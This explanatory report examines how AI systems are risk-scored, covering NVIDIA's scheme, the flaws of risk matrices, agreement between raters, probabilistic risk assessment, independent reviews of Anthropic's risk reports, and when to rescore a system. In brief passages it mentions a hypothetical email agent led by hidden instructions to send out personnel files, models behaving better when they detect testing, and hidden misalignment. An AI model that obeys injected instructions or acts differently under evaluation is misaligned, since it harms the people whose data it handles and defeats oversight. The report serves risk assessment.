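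Simkin and colleagues include a template with the same hazard and the same three kinds of safeguard, in which the score falls from 49 to 5. Their table of values can produce the 5, for example as 1 × 2.5 × 2, but not the 49, which may be only a placeholder. Each bracket can only add up to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest possible score below 64 is 48.

The gaps in the scale also affect any limit a team sets. Above 32, the only possible scores are 36, 40, 48 and 64, so limits of 50 and 60 would stop the same hazards.

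A bigger problem is that NVIDIA's severity bracket contains only duration and speed of onset, with no term for how many people a hazard harms or how badly. If a car's vision system loses sight of a pedestrian for one second, the fault is transient and instantaneous, so its severity is 2.5. If a photo app instantly and permanently attaches silly captions to holiday pictures, the severity is 4. With the other factors equal, the captions get the higher risk score. NVIDIA's preliminary levels take some account of how serious mistakes are in a given industry, but the hazard score does not.

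The last bracket raises the score of hazards that are hard to notice or predict. Krisper objects to a similar detection factor in an older engineering method, asking whether a hazard is less severe just because people can detect it. Detection can make a hazard less severe if it comes early enough to prevent the harm, but a watermark that exposes a fake video a week after an election comes too late to do that.

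### How multiplying can reverse the true order

Ratings from 1 to 5 usually form an *ordinal scale*, whose numbers show order but not distance. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Under the classification of scales Krisper uses, ordinal ratings can only be compared. Adding requires equal intervals, as with temperatures, and multiplying requires true ratios, as with weights or probabilities.

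This may sound like a technicality, but it can put hazards in the wrong order. Take two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Level 2 (5%) | Level 5 (1,000 people) | 2 × 5 = 10 | 50 |
| B | Level 4 (60%) | Level 3 (20 people) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |

If the organisation stops any system with a hazard scoring 12 or more, it stops B and passes A, although A would harm about four times as many people on average. This happens because the ratings shrink the difference in severity more than the difference in likelihood. A would harm 50 times as many people as B, but its severity rating is only 1.67 times as high. B's probability is 12 times A's, but its likelihood rating is only twice as high.

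Using different labels would change the scores. If each level on both scales is worth five times the one below (1, 5, 25, 125, 625), A and B tie at 3,125. If only severity uses those labels, A scores 1,250 and B scores 100. All of these labels keep the levels in the right order, so the team can't choose between them from the ratings alone.

The direction of the scale can also change the ranking. JPT reports that in five of the 30 oil-industry papers that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed, the lowest numbers stood for the worst hazards. If the team reverses both scales in this way, A becomes 4 × 1 = 4 and B becomes 2 × 3 = 6. A lower product is now worse, so A moves ahead of B although the facts are the same.

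Multiplying also magnifies small differences at the edge of a band. On the UK toolkit's scale, a probability of 4.9% rates 1 and 5.1% rates 2, though no realistic amount of testing would let the hospital tell them apart. For a hazard with a severity of 5, the higher rating doubles the score from 5 to 10, which exceeds the hospital's limit.

The combined number ranks two hazards correctly when one is in a higher band for both likelihood and severity. It can rank them incorrectly when one is more likely and the other more severe, which is also when a team most needs help comparing them.

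Simkin and colleagues partly anticipate such criticism. They write that the exact quantity of each risk gives little insight, and that relative levels across models and types of risk are far more valuable. But multiplying ordinal ratings can also put risks in the wrong order. In their formula, a high-probability hazard can score at most four times as high as a very-low-probability one with the same other ratings, even if it is a thousand times as likely. The formula can also undervalue good engineering, because a filter that prevents 99.9% of incidents can cut the score by only three-quarters.

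### Cox's case against risk matrices

Cox (2008), the best-known critic of risk matrices, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can also place a smaller risk above a larger one, and its levels are a poor guide to where money for safeguards would do the most good. Different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

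Krisper takes an example from Cox's work that compares two fuel leaks under a US military standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak rates medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, compared with ten for the second.

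Krisper summarises Cox's three conditions for a sound matrix. Every hazard at the top level should carry more risk than every hazard at the bottom level. A small change in likelihood or severity should not move a hazard straight from the bottom level to the top. Hazards at the same level should carry roughly the same risk, though no matrix can fully meet this condition. Most of the 30 oil-industry papers contained inconsistently coloured matrices, with some "red" cells less risky than some "yellow" ones.

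A consistent matrix also gives some strange ratings. Krisper shows a five-by-five version, with each side divided into equal bands from 0 to 100, that has 17 low cells, five medium and three high. It rates a hazard with the greatest possible severity and a 39% likelihood as low. A reader can be sure from the levels alone which of two hazards is the greater risk only when one is low and the other high, which is true of about one pair in six if hazards are spread evenly over the grid.

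Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than chance when severity rises as likelihood falls. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each at 0.5, and a hazard's likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 as low, because both values are below 0.5, and the hazard's true risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. It rates a hazard with severity 0.7 and likelihood 0.05 as medium, but that hazard's true risk is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. In this setup, every medium hazard carries less risk than every low one.

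That pattern is plausible because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which therefore tend to be rare. Vatanpour and colleagues found it in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. The low level covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly between low and medium. Reversals appeared only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the overall trend. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice for these data.

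This test was lenient because the researchers derived each infection's severity figure from the matrix's own categories, which ran from 10 for very low severity to 100,000 for very high. The "true" risks therefore depended partly on the matrix, and an independent measure of severity might have revealed more errors.

### How people use them, and what the defenders say

A mathematically crude matrix could still help people decide. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants, on how well people understand matrices. Participants compared flood risks, for example by judging which of two risks had been made less likely by the larger amount. In the first experiment, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers out of 18 and people who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.2,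 a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the labels. They told all the participants that each step on every scale meant a fivefold increase. Some saw the levels numbered 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average rose from 7.6 to 10.4. So part of the ordinal problem comes from how people read the numbers, since they seem to treat a 4 as slightly more than a 3 even after learning that it means five times as much. The participants were members of the public, however, and professional risk managers may do better.

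In *Which risk should I fix?*, Sutherland and Protopopescu report that people favour changes that move a risk from one colour of cell to another, and that highly numerate people show this bias most. A project team with a fixed limit might similarly prefer a safeguard that lowers one hazard from 10 to 8 over one that lowers another from 25 to 15.

Ratings can vary with the person who gives them, whatever the labels and colours. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, found that assessors of public leisure activities could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection.

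Defenders of risk matrices reply that a rough ranking still directs attention. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix but have it "inform, but not drive" decisions. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews methods that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could borrow from other industries. It lists several faults in risk matrices, but it also describes matrices as easy to use and helpful for comparing different types of risk, and strongly recommends them to any such company that doesn't yet use them.

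The reply is convincing when a team is deciding what to look at first. If the matrix ranks the third-worst hazard first, the team gets to the worst one a little later. The reply is much weaker when a score determines whether a project halts, because a hazard scored too low may get no further attention. A team could use a high score as a reason to look closer without using a low score to dismiss a hazard that could kill many people.

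*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for public warnings that keeps the matrix but bases the warning level on probability forecasts. Krisper would replace matrices with probability estimates.

### Adding up many small risks

A system can have dozens of hazards, and the hospital's limit applies to each one separately. Suppose a system has 30 independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of killing someone during the year. Each rates 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so each scores 5 and falls below the limit of 8. The chance that at least one kills someone during the year is about 71%.

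Adding the scores wouldn't fix this. Twenty trivial hazards with a score of 1 would add up to 20, the same as one likely catastrophe (4 × 5), and a team could lower its total by listing fewer hazards. The international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote rules out such addition for matrices, because no number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Simkin and colleagues ask teams to categorise "cumulative risk" but give no rule for calculating it.

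Scoring hazards one by one also lets a team lower its scores by describing the hazards in more detail. As *Risk assessment at AGI companies* notes, more detail produces more risks with lower ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* calls this "accident splitting", defining one safety issue as several accidents that each appear less risky. Suppose the hospital's under-triage hazard has an 18% chance of causing a death or lasting damage in a year. It rates 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so its score of 10 is a breach. If the team instead lists under-triage separately for four groups of patients, the chance for each group might be about 4.8%. Each hazard then rates 1 for likelihood and scores 5, so the same model passes. The team may do this in good faith, because a more detailed list is often better for engineers.

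Unlike ratings, real quantities such as expected deaths can be added. If 30 hazards each have a 4% chance per year of killing one person, the total is 1.2 expected deaths a year, whether or not the hazards are linked. But the chance of at least one death depends on the links. If a single fault would set off all 30 hazards together, that chance is only 4%, but the fault would kill 30 people. A board that cares about both figures needs to know which hazards share a cause.

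It also needs a limit that matches what the team has measured. Nicholls, writing about industrial plants, warns against comparing the risk from a single accident scenario with a criterion for total risk, unless the analyst also estimates what the other scenarios add. If the hospital's board will accept a 10% chance that the model kills anyone in a year, and the model has 30 equal and independent hazards, each hazard can have at most about a 0.35% chance of causing a death that year. The lowest likelihood band on the UK scale covers everything below 5%, so the team can't tell from a rating of 1 whether a hazard is within its share.

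## How far the scores can be trusted

A team's risk score can mislead even if the team avoids the arithmetic errors that come with rating scales. Another team might rate the same system differently, or both might agree and still misjudge how much harm the system will do. A team might also rate its system low because a high score would delay its project. These problems need separate checks, since agreement between assessors doesn't show that their score is right.

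### When several people rate the same thing

Agreement between raters is the easiest of these to measure, because it takes only a few people and a list of things to rate. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, reports one of the better results. One rater scored the threats, and eight people from universities and industry then applied the same scoring rules. Their ratings fell in the same severity band as the first rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5%.

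The design helped the eight raters agree. After practising on two examples, they answered 21 narrow questions about each threat instead of choosing a score or band themselves, and a formula turned their answers into a band. Two raters can therefore disagree on several questions and still end up in the same band. The 92.5% also includes agreement by chance, which can be substantial if most threats fall in one band.

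Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their ratings matched 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.58 if a two-level disagreement counts as twice as bad as a one-level disagreement, and 0.73 if it counts as four times as bad. Most disagreements were about controls that the developers had documented but that left nothing in the system for assessors to inspect. For example, the documentation might mention vulnerability scanning that no automatic check enforced.

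Being within one level sounds close, but for the hospital's under-triage hazard, one level of likelihood made the difference between passing and a breach.

Experts can disagree more when they rate whole products. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), experts scored 75 add-on "skills" for medical research AI agents. Their ranks were within one step of each other for 74.7% of the skills and at least two steps apart for the rest. An automated audit came within one step of the experts' consensus more often, for 82.7%. Some of its largest disagreements with the experts came from a veto rule that put any skill that failed a critical check in the "reject" range, however good the rest of its design was. The experts gave these skills much higher scores.

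Raters agreed least in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), in which three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the rest came from disagreement among the raters and measurement error. Disagreement was greatest on the items with the highest stakes. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the reliability of a single rater was 0.087 on a scale where 0.60 counts as good, and averaging all three raters raised it only to 0.223. Reaching 0.60 would take about 16 raters, by the standard formula for averaging.

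When one of the three experts gave a high rating, the others tended to give low ones, because they held different views about what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Hiring 16 raters would therefore be the wrong remedy. Their average would be stable and look like an estimate of risk, but it would hide the disagreement about values.

In all four studies, the raters worked from items that someone else had chosen. A project team also has to decide which hazards to list and how to describe them, so scores in real projects probably vary more. Research on similar scoring outside AI, such as Ball and Watt's work on leisure activities, also gives reason for doubt.

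### Comparing scores with real harm

To find out whether scores match harm, researchers would have to collect scores for many systems, follow those systems after release and count the people they hurt. But Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that there are still very few direct measurements of the harm that large language models do.

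Even with good records, high scores would be hard to check, because organisations act on them. Suppose a company scores 100 systems, adds safeguards to the ten with the highest scores and then sees no serious incidents among those ten. The scores might have been wrong, or the safeguards might have worked. Low scores are easier to check, because the systems that receive them go live with few changes. A run of serious incidents among systems rated "low" would be strong evidence against the scoring method.

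A score of 10 is also hard to prove wrong because, unlike a probability, it doesn't predict anything specific. If a team gives each of 50 hazards a 10% chance of occurring within a year, about five of them should occur. If 20 do, the team has badly underestimated the risk. This is a good reason to estimate probabilities instead of assigning ratings, although the check works only for fairly common events. A team that gives a catastrophe a one-in-10,000 chance per year would have to wait far longer than a lifetime to find out whether its estimate was right.

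### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers have estimated such probabilities for decades using *probabilistic risk assessment*. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power, where analysts work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how probable each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI.

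The assessors first look for hazards in each aspect of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do, and which areas of life it could affect. This is meant to stop them from examining only the dangers that are already widely discussed. They then trace how an aspect could lead to harm, working forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm.

Next, the assessors estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Because AI has so little history of failures, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact figures. The assessors write down their evidence and assumptions, then reconcile their estimates with results from other sources, such as benchmarks and attempts to make the system misbehave. For unauthorised access to private information, for instance, the analysis suggests possible routes of attack and testing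 shows which ones work. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the people who decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that answers email and can open personnel files. An attacker could email it hidden instructions, and the agent could follow them and send out the files, which criminals could use for fraud. In this invented example, the assessors put the chance of this at 1% to 10% a year and the number of victims at 100 to 1,000. The expected number of victims is between one and 100 a year. If the company's limit is ten a year, the assessors can't tell whether the agent is over it.

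That result is frustrating, but it is less misleading than a score of 6. Bands of this kind also separate the rare risks that the UK toolkit's lowest band groups together.

The method suits AI less well than it suits power stations. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, and combine the failure rates of the parts. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network doesn't divide up in this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Assessors therefore have to estimate many of the probabilities by judgement. The total will tend to be too low, because it leaves out any pathway they fail to think of.

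Some risks may be too uncertain to quantify. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical estimates where modelling is possible, and written scenarios where the error bars would be too large. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numbers, because the field has a long record of incidents and AI will probably cause minor harm there before major harm. They are more doubtful about quantifying the severity of losing control of an AI system, or damage to fundamental rights.

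### From hacking puzzles to a probability

In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues tried to turn test results into a probability. In their scenario, a criminal group sends carefully targeted emails to a large American company, gets into its systems, installs malware and steals data or money. The scenario has six components: the number of groups that would try, how often each would try, the chance of success at each of three steps, and the damage from a successful attack.

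The study estimated only one of the six, the chance that the criminals succeed in developing and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had earlier put this chance at 25% if the criminals had no help from AI. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a test of 40 hacking puzzles with the fastest human team's time recorded for each. Times for the five ranged from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts assumed that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it in their group, and two and a half to revise it.

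The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood it. The other five gave these final estimates for the first four puzzles:

| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
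| 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |

Overall, the experts thought that the AI models of 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The experts' estimates for the 244-minute puzzle average about 48%, but none was within six points of that. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such a puzzle would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that puzzles are tidy and isolated, while building real malware is messy. Because the groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure, more puzzle results would not bring their estimates closer together. Murray and colleagues suggest tests closer to the real task, such as studies of how much better people perform with a model's help.

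Discussion also made the experts look more certain than they were. Group A's first estimates for that puzzle ranged from 40% to 60%, and its final ones from 55% to 60%. A company that had consulted only group A would have seen close agreement on a figure nearly twice as high as group B's. If the other two steps were just as uncertain, an expert who always estimated high could put the chance of a whole attack succeeding about six times higher than one who always estimated low. Estimating the number of attackers and the damage they do would add further uncertainty.

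Those estimates came in a larger follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack to get the expected annual damage. Experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer then draws a value from every range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the damage estimate is.

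Scoring risk this way takes a lot of expert time. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, a risk model often has tens of factors, and each needs an estimate at five levels of AI capability. With 20 factors, each expert would make 100 estimates and then revise them. Nine human experts worked on only one of the nine attacks, and the researchers also used language models as experts to produce estimates in large numbers.

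In seven of the nine models, the best AI of 2025 increased the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and disagreed more as the test tasks got harder. The simulated experts came close to the humans on probabilities, but they estimated a lower total risk and were more certain of their answers, especially for highly capable AI. Their narrower range may be no more accurate, but it could reassure a board more than the human experts' estimates would. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes recent results with simulated experts as promising, but human specialists as the most valid, though scarce, source.

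Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. A team can still use their models to find the steps that matter most or that experts dispute. It would be a mistake to halt or continue a project because such an estimate fell just above or below a fixed limit.

### What a clean test can prove

Testing can replace some of this judgement, but, as with the video recommender, it takes a great many tests without a failure to show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a team needs enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%. For small *p*, this takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

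A team needs about 300 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, and 300,000 to rule out one in 100,000. If a person spends a minute judging each result, 300,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about three working years. If one of those trials fails, the team needs roughly 474,000 in total, with no second failure, to rule out the same rate.

Under the same rule, a system that passes a smaller test of 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of about three in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or higher would pass such a test no more than 5% of the time, not that the system has a 95% chance of being safe.

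Even this rule depends on trials that resemble real use. A team that produces 300,000 trials by rewording 300 questions may learn little more than it would from 300 trials. Attackers also don't behave like a random sample of users, since they search for the rare input that works and then repeat it. The rule also fails if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, and more trials of the same kind would not fix that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

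### Developers who rate their own models

In most of the schemes described so far, the organisation that wants to launch a system also scores it. A high score means more paperwork, a delay or a halt, so the assessors have a reason to prefer a low one. This can bias the scores even when the assessors are honest. If a team can't tell which of two bands a hazard belongs in, it can defend either rating, and only one of them may let the project continue. Adding assessors from the same organisation won't remove the bias, because they share the same interest in the result.

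Anthropic's August 2026 report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had raised this rating from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic defends the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model without the company's knowledge.

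METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its assessment of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

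That last doubt is the most serious, because a "low" rating is hardly evidence of safety if the method would give a dangerous model the same rating. METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing.

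METR has been more critical of another Anthropic rating. Anthropic's February 2026 report rated the risk from AI that automates research and development as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Those employees probably knew the models better than anyone outside the company, but they were judging their own employer's models.

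For the August report, METR had much more access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had better access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind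 them.

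## Scoring again as a system is built and changed

Even a score that every assessor agrees on can go out of date. In the hospital's final design, the nurse ranks the patients first and the model can only move them up. The team scored under-triage for this design at 1 × 5 = 5. Suppose the code stays the same and the model performs in its first year as it did in testing, but the nurses come to rely on it and rank patients less carefully. The team finds several near misses in the incident reports and raises the likelihood to 2. The score is now 10, which is over the hospital's limit of 8.

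No test before release could have measured this, because the nurses' habits changed only once they had the model. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists several ways of estimating likelihood, which become available at different stages. At the design stage, experts can draw on records of the existing service, such as how often its users make errors. After the team has tested the model, trial releases show how often things go wrong with real users, and the live service later provides records of incidents.

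As a system is built and used, the team gets better evidence about its risks, but the system becomes harder to change. The hospital could have dropped the approach after a few meetings at the design stage, but after a year of operation it would have to retrain staff who depend on the model. The team therefore needs an early score, while changes are easy, and later scores, because it will know more.

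### Matching each design stage with a test

NVIDIA ties its assessments to a development process called a V-model. As Simkin and colleagues describe it, the left side of the V runs from the product's requirements down to the design of its parts, and each stage has a matching test stage on the right. NVIDIA uses separate Vs for the system, the model and the dataset, and teams go through them several times as the product matures or new hazards are discovered.

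For a car that must detect pedestrians, the system requirement might be that it brakes for a person crossing an unlit road, which the team checks on a test track. The model requirement might be a maximum miss rate on night-time images, and the dataset requirement might be a minimum number of such images. If the car fails on the track but the model passes its own test, the team might look at the camera and the brakes first.

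These tests only check requirements that somebody wrote down. NVIDIA therefore has teams describe the *operational design domain* (the conditions the product is meant to work in and the people it affects) and use that description to structure the test data. Teams also have to identify conditions that affect the model's predictions but that they can't measure or haven't labelled. If nobody has labelled which images show wet roads, a good average result could hide terrible performance in the rain.

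Testing everything rigorously after each change would be slow, so Simkin and colleagues suggest assessments at 50% confidence during development and at 95% to 99% for the published results. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 700 trials without a failure at 50% confidence, 3,000 at 95% and 4,600 at 99%. Assessments at 50% confidence are fine for spotting trends but a bad basis for deciding whether a system is under a limit, because a system with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

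### Events that call for a new score

NVIDIA reviews its assessments periodically and repeats them after certain events. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list of such events for developers of the most capable models. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act, and 13 independent experts developed it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

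| What has changed | Examples from NVIDIA | Examples from the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The technology matures, or a component changes significantly | Further training, more tools, or more computing power when the model runs |
| Its use | Operating conditions change | Its use or its integration into other systems changes materially |
| The record of harm | A hazard occurs with high severity or frequency | A serious incident or near miss, even with a similar model |
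| Knowledge | None | Test methods improve, or the old assessment turns out to be inaccurate |
| Time | Periodic review | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |

The knowledge row is easy to forget because researchers can find that the old tests missed something even when the system and its users haven't changed.

Both lists depend on somebody judging that a change is "significant" or "material", so small changes can go unscored. If a team updates a model every month and each update raises the rate of serious errors by 3%, no single update looks significant, but the rate doubles in two years. The team can catch this by comparing each version with the last one it fully scored, instead of with last month's.

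The Code also has a more precise trigger. Developers must state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and update their assessment if one occurs. The hospital could have written that its score of 5 holds only while the nurses' own rankings stay as accurate as they were before the model arrived. A monthly check would then have caught the problem earlier, perhaps before any near misses.

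Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. After an incident, it only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time", so a second incident could happen before the update.

A new assessment may move a system to a different level. Simkin and colleagues give the example of a product that moves from MR3 to MR4 when its use changes from transportation to defence. Suppose a team takes software that recognises vehicles for self-driving lorries and adapts it to find vehicles for an army. Even if the model is identical, the team now has to complete a detailed assessment and get approval from the business unit's leader.

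NVIDIA requires these steps before the unit releases the new version, which is later than ideal. By then the unit may have spent a year on the work and promised the customer a date, and its leader has to decide whether to abandon the work. Rescoring the product when somebody first proposes the new use would make it much easier to reject it.

Some changes of use add hazards without raising the level. NVIDIA (2026) announced that a new model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, would extend its self-driving technology from passenger cars to industrial vehicles, humanoid robots and other machines. Transportation and robotics both rate 3 for intended use, so that change wouldn't raise the level. But a humanoid robot can fall on someone or crush a hand, and a team would find those hazards only by going through the list again.

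### What can lower a level

Under NVIDIA's rule, ordinary safeguards lower a hazard's residual score but not the model's level. The level determines how much scrutiny the model gets, and that scrutiny has to cover the safeguards too. If a safeguard could lower the level, a team could avoid a detailed assessment by relying on a filter that no one outside the team had examined.

A technical restriction on use can lower the level, but a safeguard or a clause in the licence can't. The difference between a restriction and a safeguard is small, though. A filter that blocks harmful requests is a safeguard, while a filter that blocks everything except questions about warehouse stock is a restriction. Both are software in front of the same model, and both can fail. The best argument for treating them differently is that a team can test questions about warehouse stock fairly thoroughly, but can't test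 everything somebody might ask a general model.

The rule causes a problem if the company later releases the model for download. Suppose the warehouse filter runs on the company's servers and has lowered the model's level from MR5 to MR4. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, so the level should go back to MR5, which requires approval by an independent committee. None of NVIDIA's three ratings covers how the company distributes a model, and NVIDIA's examples of events that trigger reassessment don't include a release for download. A sensible team would treat such a release as a change in operating conditions, but listing it would be safer.

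The residual scores change too. In the earlier disinformation example, three safeguards cut the score from 48 to 6.25. Two of them, the prompt filter and the limit on requests, run on the company's servers. Without them the score rises to 40, and if users can also remove the watermark, it returns to 48. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. Losing these safeguards doesn't make the model's level wrong, because the level never depended on them.

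The company also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to score the model before publication as if every removable safeguard were gone. Caputo and colleagues go further and argue that an extremely capable model may belong in an unacceptable tier regardless of its safeguards if attackers can remove or get around them.

Initial risk still matters long after a team adds safeguards. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. They also want outside evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safeguards after the model is released.

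Somebody other than the developer may also change what a model is for, and the developer may never hear about the new use. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes a service that further trains open models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron, for particular jobs. One customer, in the US Department of War, wants to speed up intelligence work. Under NVIDIA's scheme, a simple text generator is MR2 with no intended industry and MR4 in defence.

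NVIDIA partly addresses this by giving customers information. Its model cards, data sheets published with each model, record the use the developers assumed and any known limitations. NVIDIA has also announced Model Risk Bench, a framework businesses can use to assess model risk themselves. Both help customers who want to rescore a model, but neither requires them to. The English hospital rules deal with this better because they put a legal duty on the adopter as well as the developer.

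### The Oxford proposal

In a proposal from the University of Oxford, Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models sort each model into a *risk tier* at set points in its life. Each tier is a category of expected harm, with responses chosen in advance. The points follow the stages of development. *Pretraining* is the long, expensive run in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and *post-training* is the shorter training afterwards, which might teach it to refuse certain requests.

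| Point | Evidence | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Forecast from computing power, data and design | Protects the model against theft from the start, and plans later safeguards |
| During pretraining | Tests of the unfinished model | Checks the forecast and adds precautions if the model is ahead of it |
| After pretraining | Tests of the base model, plus information about post-training and likely attackers | Adds safeguards if the tier is too high |
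| After post-training | Tests of the model with its new abilities and safeguards | Adds more safeguards or considers release |
| After release | New abilities, attackers and methods of attack | Moves the model to a new tier if necessary and adds safeguards |

Tests during pretraining are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Poor performance by the model may mean little, because post-training and extra tools can make it much more capable later. But if the unfinished model's capabilities already exceed the forecast for the finished one, the forecast was too low, and the developer finds out while there is still time to prepare.

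A released model can move up a risk tier without changing, for instance because a skilled new criminal group appears or someone discovers a way around its refusals. A developer with many old models can't easily retest them all each time. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models trained with similar amounts of computing power and data, then testing one from each group. They add that researchers still have to establish whether such models respond alike to new techniques.

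### Before and during a large training run

Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the first tier is a forecast. It relies on *scaling laws*, observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. Caputo and colleagues think these allow reasonable predictions for most high-risk models. They are less confident about models specialised in fields such as biology, and about reasoning models, which can improve when given more computing power for each answer. Overall performance is also easier to forecast than a particular dangerous skill, which may be what the developer most needs to predict.

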